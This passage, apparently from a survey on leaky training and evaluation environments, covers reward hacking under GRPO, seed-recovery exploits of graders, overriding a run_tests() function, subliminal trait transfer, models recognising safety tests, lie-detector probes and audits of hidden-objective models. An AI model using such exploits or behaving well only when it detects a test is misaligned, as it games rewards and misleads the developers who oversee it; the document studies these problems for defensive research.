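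Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what the animal sensed. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by using its most recent reward to decide what to do next, refusing the next object after food and eating it after poison. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

The order of the variables reveals more of the answer in a causal-discovery task that Shao and colleagues examined. The task is to work out from data which variables influence which, and the hard part is finding the direction of each influence. The generator always listed causes before their effects, so considering only earlier variables as possible causes raised a program's score from 0.018 to 0.639. This program was also constructed as a probe, and it doesn't look suspicious because assuming an order is common in causal discovery.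 Shuffling the variables removes the clue.

In video games, the predictable input is the level. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, 16 simple games whose levels come from a generator. In one experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, starting each attempt at the first level and moving on whenever they completed one. They became competent at the early levels of most games and seemed to be making progress. When Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

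Agents trained on a few hundred levels did far worse on new ones. Adding training levels helped, but in some games the gap closed only with about 10,000. Even an endless supply has limits, because agents trained on generated levels can overfit to the kind of level the generator makes, as *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) notes. Similarly, if the fresh test programs for the C compiler all followed a few templates, an agent could write a translator for those templates alone.

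### Recognising the seed

Fresh inputs help only if the agent can't predict them. Most programs get their random numbers from a *pseudorandom number generator*, a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Designers often fix the seed so they can repeat a test exactly, but then anyone who knows the seed can repeat it too.

There is less evidence that models exploit predictable inputs in training than that they exploit constants and tables. The nearest case is in Rajan (2026). *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* checked patches in the data used to fine-tune a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. One patch used the state of the random number generator to detect the seeds that the tests used, then returned answers from a table written into the code. No reinforcement learning run produced the patch,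 and it is unknown whether the fine-tuned model learned to do the same. But the patch was in the training data because it had passed its tests, which is how a verifier would have selected it, and the model then trained on it as an example of good work.

Other cases come from deliberate attacks. Rajan describes one in which a program had to decode data stored as DNA. The attacking model wrote a program that regenerated the original text from the grader's fixed seed instead. The model could read the verifier, which a policy in training normally can't do, and the benchmark's maintainers have since fixed the task.

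Shao and colleagues showed that a program may not even need to know the seed. Their task was a *bandit* problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards and has to learn which is best. The exploit worked in four steps:

1. Try about 200,000 possible seeds, generating the first round of data from each.
2. Keep the seed whose data matches the real first round to twelve decimal places.
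3. Rebuild the random number generator from that seed and read off the hidden reward settings.
4. Choose the best option in every round.

The score rose from about 0.4 for a genuine strategy to a perfect 1.0. This was another constructed probe, so it shows what is possible rather than what policies do. However, Shao and colleagues mention that the builders of another benchmark, EdgeBench, saw agents overfit to seeds that the judge reused.

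Their remedy is to draw seeds from a cryptographic source that the agent can't search. The protection depends on the number of possible seeds. At a million seeds a second, a program could try all 200,000 in a fifth of a second and every 32-bit seed in about 72 minutes, but trying every 128-bit seed would take about 10²⁵ years. The designer can still keep the test repeatable by saving the seed where the agent can't reach it.

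### Predicting the random numbers

A policy might also skip the seed and learn to predict the numbers directly. Two papers from 2025 tested whether transformers can do this. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, used *linear congruential generators*, which produce each number from the last:

next = (a × current + c) mod m

Here "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 1, the sequence begins 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. Odd and even numbers alternate, just as the food and poison did, though the sequence looks irregular. In binary, the last digit repeats every two steps, the second-to-last every four, the third-to-last every eight, and so on. The trained transformers used these cycles by copying the last digits from earlier in the sequence and working out the others from there.

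When m was the same in training and testing, a transformer with only two layers could predict sequences with unseen values of a and c, for m up to 2³². The number of terms it needed to see before it could predict the rest grew roughly as the fourth root of m, so it needed about twice as many when m was 16 times as large. The task was harder when m was also new, but a six-layer model trained on about four million sequences could predict sequences for m up to 2¹⁶.

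Modern software usually scrambles such a generator's output before using it. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) tested *permuted congruential generators*, the family that includes the default in NumPy, a widely used Python library. For the largest generator they tested, with m = 2²², they used a model with about 50 million parameters and 5 billion training tokens. The model's accuracy passed 90% only after it had seen about half the square root of m, or roughly 1,000 numbers. From m = 2²⁰ upwards, training from scratch failed within their training budget, so they had to start from a model that had already learned a smaller generator.

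NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state. If the same pattern held at that size, a model would need about nine billion billion numbers before it could predict the next one. These transformers also trained only on the output of such generators, whereas a policy's tasks expose it to just the few random numbers that shape them. Neither paper suggests that a language model would learn this skill by accident.

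An agent that can run code has better options than learning the pattern. Tao and Barkeshli cite a conventional attack from 2020 that recovers the state of a 128-bit generator of this family from 64 outputs if the attacker knows its settings. The attack takes up to 20,000 hours of processor time, which is more than a training task would allow but far less than trying every seed. A designer who expects agents to see a generator's raw output should therefore use a cryptographic generator to produce that output, not only to choose the seed.

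## What do synthetic alignment datasets reveal that they should not?

The environments described so far leaked an answer, a hidden test or a random seed. Data for *alignment*, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, often has no gold answer. It consists of judgements about which of two replies is better, examples of good conduct, and staged situations in which a model could misbehave. Language models write much of this material, and its regularities can reveal the labels as well as facts about the generator, such as which model wrote a text or what instructions that model had.

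### What a reward model learns from pairs

Developers often turn preferences into a training signal by fitting a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number. The data are pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected reply to the same prompt. Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes. This formula from 1952 converts the two rewards into the probability that the chosen reply wins:

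P(chosen wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

Training adjusts the rewards to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. Only the difference d matters, so the reward model can use anything that consistently separates chosen from rejected replies, whether or not it makes a reply better.

Suppose the two replies in each pair always differ by 100 words and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that scores replies only by length, with the same bonus for every extra word, fits these choices best by adding ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, per 100 words. This preference is mild, but a policy trained against the reward model can exploit it by writing much longer replies. A reply 500 words longer than its rival scores 2.03 higher, which the formula converts into an 88% chance of winning, although annotators never compared replies that far apart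 in length.

Singhal and colleagues made length the standard example of this problem in 2023. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that they showed longer replies are chosen disproportionately often in preference datasets, and that later work found reinforcement learning greatly amplifies a slight skew toward length.

Format is a stronger cue than length in some newer measurements. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges preferred structured replies 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time, and traced such preferences to the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for cues in RewardBench2, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. In the part that tests whether replies stay focused, nine of the ten strongest cues for rejected replies were unrelated to particular words, and most were features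 like length and the number of list items. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label without error. A reward model could therefore score well on parts of this benchmark by using the same cues that spoil its training, which makes the measurement unreliable too.

Chosen and rejected replies can be even easier to tell apart when different models wrote them. Designers can make pairs cheaply without annotators by taking every chosen reply from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. The strong model's replies are probably better, but they also have its habits of phrasing, and small classifiers can detect such habits in machine-written distractors. A reward model could fit every pair by identifying which model wrote each reply, and a policy trained against it would learn to sound like the strong model. Taking both replies from the same model removes this cue.

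Most remedies deal with one cue at a time. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several for length, including balanced datasets, explicit penalties, and ODIN, which splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and discards the length part. The designer has to name each cue in advance. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that when a reward model relies on several correlated cues, suppressing one redirects the policy towards the others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested extra pairs written to break the link between several such cues and the label. Fine-tuning on them reduced the reward models' average miscalibration by a modest 6.9%.

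Removing a cue can also remove information, because longer replies are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which balancing the data by length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer reply. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that state-of-the-art reward models can overcorrect and penalise length. The paper therefore counts length as a bias if verbosity alone makes the reward model prefer a wrong answer, rather than aiming for a reward that ignores length everywhere. It tests this on school mathematics questions, where a reply can grow or shrink without its answer changing. The same approach would work for apologetic refusals. Refusing is right when a request is dangerous, so designers would test whether the reward model still prefers the apology when the request is harmless.

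### Numbers that carry a preference

Instead of comparing replies, a developer can have a *teacher* model write demonstrations and train a *student* model to imitate them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that the student can acquire traits that the demonstrations never mention, which they called *subliminal learning*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

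1. Give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction, telling it that it loves a certain animal.
2. Have it continue 30,000 number sequences, discard anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on those sequences, without the system prompt.
4. Ask this student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher that had no such prompt.

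Students whose teacher preferred an animal generally named it more often than the control did. Some of the largest effects came from replacing animals with politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Trump in about 0.06% of its replies, while the student of a teacher that preferred Trump named him in about 78%. But Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on sequences from teachers that preferred those animals. Chess moves also transmitted preferences less well than numbers, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

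Cloud and colleagues explain the role of a shared base model with a mathematical argument, which a simplified version can convey. Let the student start with weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step to reduce its squared error against the teacher, its weights move by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this movement and d is

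dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. The argument fails if the student starts from a different model, because its weights respond differently and d means nothing to it.

This explanation covers teachers whose weights have changed. A teacher given its trait only by a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so the transfer needs another explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a fixed direction in the model's internal activations. Adding the student's direction to the original model produced the trait, and removing the teacher's direction while generating the training data prevented the transfer.

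Subliminal learning may not require a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of topics. But broad prompts may also let through ordinary hints that a different model could understand.

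Nief, Fu and colleagues doubt that the channel is reliable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) studies LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Transfer was strongest when the size of the add-on, called its *rank*, was intermediate (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of replies when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% when the prompt was empty, close to the original model's 8.9%.

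These results weaken the case that Ministral is immune, since van der Weijden and colleagues tested it only at rank 8, where the effect for eagles also looked weak in Qwen. The results are somewhat reassuring for developers who train all of a model's weights. But Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public, so it is unclear whether those results depended on LoRA.

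A developer could not easily catch the problem by inspecting the data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the biased teacher's sequences from the control's, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.53. This score could reflect a faint but real difference, so they go a little too far in considering the two sets inseparable. With 3,000 test sequences of each kind, chance would rarely move the AUROC more than 0.015 from 0.5. Fine-tuning accumulates small influences from 10,000 examples, so a difference too faint to help classify any one example could still affect the model.

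Inspecting the text helps even less when the teacher only assigns scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained with GRPO on its own replies, using rewards from a language-model judge. The student still acquired the judge's traits, although it never saw anything the judge wrote.

### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

Demonstrations can also pass on a tendency that is partly visible, if the designer checks only the final answer. Researchers showed this in 2025 with GPT-4o-mini and simple coding problems. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially, which the researchers counted as a hack.

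Researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to hack, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten solutions per problem and used a language-model judge and a manual check to keep only the honest ones, which left 146 examples with correct labels. They deleted the instruction to hack from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples.

The resulting model hacked significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same solutions made the model hack less.

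The most likely cause is the reasoning before each solution. In half of the reasoning texts, the model mentioned the test cases. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it recognised that a test was wrong. In one, it considered a workaround for the faulty tests before writing correct code. Every label on the code was correct, but the model also trained on the reasoning, which nobody had labelled. The researchers had not tried training on the code alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

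The researchers tested whether the effect was purely subliminal by training other models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, though, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. This suggests that the readable content of the examples contributes to the effect, in addition to any hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini. The researchers don't think the effect explains why frontier models hack, but it does show that filtering by outcome doesn't remove the influence of the prompt that produced the data.

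Even documents that only describe a behaviour can change how often a model does it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had a language model write two sets of documents, one describing Claude as often hacking its rewards and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations. In the largest model, the first set raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% and the second lowered it to 3.5%. A designer could not have predicted the direction of either effect by counting keywords, because the two sets used related keywords about equally often.

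As a side effect, the second set also raised from 0.5% to 2.2% the share of replies in which the largest model reasoned about seeking reward. Hu and colleagues suspect the cause was the documents arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. Realistic further training removed the most harmful effects of the first set, including a rise in deception, but some smaller effects remained.

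### Tests that look like tests

Developers test whether a model would deceive its users or sabotage its work by staging situations that give it the chance. A leak that lets the model tell these situations from real use undermines the test, because the model may then behave well only when tested.

Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked frontier models to tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. On the newer collection in *EvalDetectBench*, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each of the three closed-source developers had its best score from its newest model.

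OpenAI's tests were even easier to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

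Studies of this kind can also leak their answers. Li and colleagues had six models write replies in real-use transcripts and judge one another's, and found that the writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. If a study took its real transcripts mainly from Claude and its tests from other models, a judge could tell them apart by recognising Claude's style. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem because GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in both groups.

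A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words. Counting a model's remarks about being tested therefore gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 put such awareness into words significantly more than earlier models did.

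One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues kept each conversation up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. On three measures of awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, the method had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases.

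It is worse at predicting the size of some changes. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Rare disasters are even harder to predict, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

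Staged tests are still necessary for such cases, and designers can make them more realistic. In the auditing tool Petri, an auditor model plays both the user and the computer for the model under test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the auditor draft each step several times, and a copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and picked the most realistic one. They then showed the tested model a finished audit beside a real transcript and asked which was more realistic, a comparison that a perfect imitation would win half the time.

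| Tested model | Audit wins, standard Petri | Audit wins, refined steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even these gains may be somewhat inflated, because the same model picked the drafts and judged the results. The models also behaved differently in the refined, more realistic audits. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps on its own initiative, such as emailing a regulator, because the audits no longer combined clear wrongdoing with a blunt order to stand down. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. The cruder audits had therefore made GPT-5.5 look worse and Sonnet 4.6 look better.

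A test can still be useful if the model recognises it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by an unconvincing environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. When ordinary coding tasks were run in the simulated environment, the best model tested could tell the results from real use only 62% of the time. Scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research remained recognisable. Souly and colleagues argue that a model given such a task in real use would also be suspicious, so the test could still predict its behaviour. This works only if the task arouses about as much suspicion in real use as in the test.

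### Lie detectors that read the instructions

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Researchers build lie detectors by training probes on honest and dishonest replies, but models rarely lie unprompted, so researchers usually have to ask them to lie.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical dataset, in which the system prompt tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive, and the user asks whether a statement is true. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The instruction therefore almost determines the label. Suppose half of 1,000 transcripts contain the instruction to deceive, and the model follows it in 90% of them. A probe that detects only the instruction, and has learned nothing about lying, correctly classifies the 500 truthful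 transcripts and 450 of the others, for an accuracy of 95%.

The researchers put each statement in either the training set or the test set. This stops a probe from memorising facts, but the instruction still appears in both sets, so their tests on other kinds of lies are more informative than accuracy on the original kind.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and finds that they differ most in the composition of their training data. In one test set, the model plays characters who contradict the facts. This separates falsehood from intent to deceive, which ordinary training data combines, because an actor's line can be false without being meant to deceive.

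Larger datasets don't automatically solve this. *Telling FIBS* (2026) introduces 163,016 transcripts, about three-quarters of them built by adding follow-up questions to existing datasets. For most of the models tested, other models wrote all of the transcripts, so the probe learned from a model reading another model's lie. The activations may be different when a model tells a lie itself. The probes still detected sabotage in agent tasks, so some of what they learned must carry over.

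*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives a more general defence. It trained probes on simple true and false facts, varied the subject matter, and tested them on ten richer deception datasets. It concluded that probes detect intent rather than particular content. This is stronger evidence against probes detecting subject matter than against their detecting instructions, because an instruction to deceive normally produces the intent as well. A dataset could separate intent from instructions by including many cases in which the model refuses an order to deceive, and others in which it lies without being told to.

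### Flawed models that are too easy to catch

Researchers test their auditing methods on *model organisms*, which are models trained to have hidden flaws. The training can make a flaw easier to find than one that arose naturally, in which case a successful audit is weak evidence that the method works.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an auditing game at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, all with access to the training data, which included synthetic documents about the reward model errors that the hidden objective was to exploit. A developer auditing its own model would also have the training data, so searching it is a fair method. But a model that picked up a bad objective by accident probably wouldn't have training documents that spell it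 out.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the training method matters. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, and others from chat transcripts demonstrating it. All were then trained to resist confessing. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best extra tool, which has the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%.

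Most of the improvement came from the models trained on documents, where success reached 86.6% with one form of resistance training and 82.6% with the other. The gains were modest for models trained on transcripts, and largely disappeared after the stronger resistance training. The tool probably works better on the document-trained models because they learned to continue raw text during training, so it brings back something like the original documents. Testing the tool only on those models would therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

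Fine-tuning also leaves traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran random web text through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They translated this difference into related words and also added it to the model's activations as it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and adding the difference made the model write about cakes in reply to unrelated prompts.

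An investigating agent with this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. One of the 33 was a subliminal-learning model that had acquired a preference for cats after training only on numbers, and "cat" was among the top words for its activation difference. A trait that is almost invisible in the training data can therefore be easy to detect in the trained model.

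Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. All the training examples share a topic, so the model can reduce its error by representing that topic all the time. When they removed the difference from the activations, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text. Mixing the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text mostly hid the traces from the agent. However, the models also learned the intended false facts less well, most of all Llama 3.2 1B.

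Broad fine-tuning, such as teaching a model to chat, left few or no traces, so a method that reads them may fail on an ordinary commercial model. It could still help someone who downloads a model that a stranger fine-tuned on a narrow topic, because the traces would show what the stranger trained it to do.

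## When does training exploit a leak, and what does the model carry away?

A leak in the training data doesn't always become a shortcut in the model. One agent beat every real C compiler with a lookup table, while the policy trained on GooseReason showed no sign of using a faint difference in style. The outcome depends largely on how often the policy comes across the leak and how much more reward it gets by using it.

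### What one lucky attempt is worth

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each attempt's reward r_i with those of its group. The resulting weight is called the attempt's *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

GRPO can therefore reinforce a shortcut directly only if some attempt uses it and earns more than the group's average.

A benchmark of interventions against reward hacking provides a worked case. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medium and hard programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. If the model defined its own `run_tests()`, its version replaced the real one, so it could pass without solving the problem. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its attempts. If that rate is the same for every problem, the chance that a group of 16 attempts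 contains at least one hack is

1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁶ ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4%. That sounds negligible, but each training step used 256 attempts, so about one step in five would contain a hack. Eighty steps would contain about 18 even if the rate never rose. The model usually discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it hacked on about 79% of new problems.

GRPO reinforces a hack more strongly when fewer of the other attempts in its group succeed. If k of G attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, each rewarded attempt has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). The table shows what happens when a group of 16 contains one successful hack.

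| Honest solutions in the group | Advantage of the hack and of each honest solution | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.48 | −0.67 |
| 8 | +0.88 | −1.13 |
| 12 | +0.48 | −2.08 |
| 15 | 0 | no failures |

Training reinforces a hack most strongly on problems the policy can't solve. On those problems, groups without a hack contain only failures and teach the policy nothing, so everything it learns there comes from hacks. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with guessing. When a task has few possible answers, a lucky guess can get a high advantage, and training then moves the policy towards guessing.

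The formula does not favour hacks over honest solutions, since both have the same advantage within a group. Li and colleagues, who ran the multiplication experiment with shared wrong answers, use this to define a neutral baseline. Suppose training maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Every answer that earns the same reward on a problem grows by the same factor. If a model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and hacks 0.09% of the time, hacks make up about 0.4% of its rewarded answers before training and the same share afterwards. If it solves the problem only 0.01% of the time, hacks make up 90%.

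In this idealised picture, hacking takes over only where honest solutions are rarer than hacks. The actual policy hacked much more widely, writing its own `run_tests()` in about 93% of its responses, including 14% in which the solution was correct anyway. This is probably because the same weights handle every problem, so a habit learned on problems the policy can't solve spreads to those it can.

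### Rare hacks and stalled tasks

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, which offers tools for reinforcement learning, describes experiments that vary the starting rate and the task's difficulty separately. The company trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest. Part of the reward depended on a particular word that the prompt never requested.

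| Rewarded word | Share of stories with it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to be exploited, and that rarer hacks just take longer. The evidence is thin for the rarest hack in the table, "Tuesday". All six starting rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the word appeared in just one of 640 stories. The experiment shows that a very rare hack can take over, but GRPO would have nothing to reinforce if no attempt ever contained the hack. A single word is also much easier to produce by accident than an exploit that takes several steps.

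In another experiment, the model wrote short texts under rules such as avoiding commas, and the hidden reward was for the word "silver". The total reward was

(1 − w) × visible + w × hidden,

where w is the weight of the hidden part. "Silver" took over after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed. It took 47 steps when the only rule was one the model always satisfied. When the score was an average over seven rules and could improve gradually, it took 77.

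The advantage formula shows why both extremes are risky. If every attempt gets the same visible score, the hidden word causes all the differences in reward within the group. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels w, so even a tiny hidden reward determines the whole update. Making a task stricter can therefore increase hacking. This happened when Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which rules out "silver", because the ban was so hard to obey that the visible score stopped improving.

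### Predicting when hacking takes over

Designers can't reliably predict when hacking will become common from a model's starting rate alone. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested this in *SimHack* on 325 training runs with the `run_tests()` loophole and another that let the model hard-code the answers to visible tests. They defined the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Some models with a higher starting rate reached onset later than models with a lower one.

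Chance also strongly affects when hacking begins. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more runs with identical settings, the typical error was 23.5%. Their simulator reduced the error to 11.3%. It assigns each problem probabilities of a correct answer, a hack or something else, and learns from a few runs that use less compute how a result on one problem changes the probabilities on the others. Runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model were enough to predict the onset in a four-billion-parameter one.

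Hacking began earlier when the model made more attempts per problem, as expected. At a starting rate of 0.09%, a group of 64 attempts contains a hack 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a group of 16, and a lone hack has an advantage of 7.9 instead of 3.9. Hacking also tended to begin earlier when training started with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks.

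Problem orderings chosen with the simulator delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four other orderings. This may overstate the benefit, because one of the four put the most hackable problems first. The simulator also needs data from earlier runs in which a detector has labelled the hacks, so it can't reveal a leak that nobody has noticed.

### One exploit for every task, or one for each

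The multiplication experiment showed that a wrong answer spreads more easily when many problems accept it. The difference was especially large under GRPO, where the share of wrong answers among those rewarded fell by about 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer, but rose by 66 points when all the problems shared one.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted both kinds of wrong answer. One repair made it reject the shared answer, and the other made it reject all the individual ones. Both fixed the same number of errors, but the policy's true accuracy was higher after the first repair than after the second, by 38 points at a higher learning rate and 8 points at a lower one.

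Li and colleagues propose that this explains why studies disagree about how readily RLVR leads to hacking. They have tested the explanation only on a tiny transformer, but it fits a contrast between larger experiments. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The group tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. By contrast, the smaller Qwen3-4B learned the `run_tests()` hack within about 100 steps.

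In the `run_tests()` benchmark, one trick works on every problem, while each of EleutherAI's exploits works only with its own faulty verifier. Some of EleutherAI's exploits were also hard to find, which may explain part of the contrast. The models differ too, and learning how to exploit flaws doesn't always make a model do so unasked. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of 13 new kinds when asked to look. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% and Qwen less than 5%.

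The clearest evidence that a leak can do little damage comes from ordinary weak tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. One version of each model earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other by passing about a hundred automatically generated tests. Zhang fixed the main comparison in advance, used five random seeds, and repeated the experiment with three model families.

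After 400 steps in the main family, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems than the one trained with the weak tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). During training, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the strong ones, so they made the model look better without changing much about what it could do.

Unlike the `run_tests()` loophole, each of these leaks rewards particular wrong programs on one exercise. Most of the programs looked like honest attempts with a bug. When Zhang sampled the untrained models, they already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on 9 of the 11 exercises checked. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests did not rise during training. That share was 45.9% on exercises where a check of the untrained model had found a leak, and 2.1% on the others. Training seems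 to have kept rewarding the model's existing mistakes without teaching it to look for more.

The small difference offers only limited reassurance, because training in either version raised scores by just 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP exercises and by less on a second test. A difference at the upper limit of the interval would be a substantial part of that gain. A larger model trained for longer might also find an exploit that works across exercises, although Zhang saw no growth when training continued to 800 steps.

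### Cues that are right most of the time

A statistical cue is in between, because it works on many tasks but not all. Suppose that following a cue gives the correct answer on a share c of tasks, and that the policy passes a share V of its attempts at each task. Where the cue is right, following it earns 1 − V more than the group's average. Where it is wrong, following it earns V less. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the average push towards using the cue is

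c(1 − V) − (1 − c)V = c − V.

Training reinforces a cue while the cue is right more often than the policy, which is the same threshold as for a shared wrong answer. If a cue is right 70% of the time, training reinforces it while the policy passes half of its attempts and discourages it once the policy passes 80%. A policy that learns the honest skill slowly therefore has more time to pick up the cue, and one that can tell which tasks it can't solve may go on using the cue for those.

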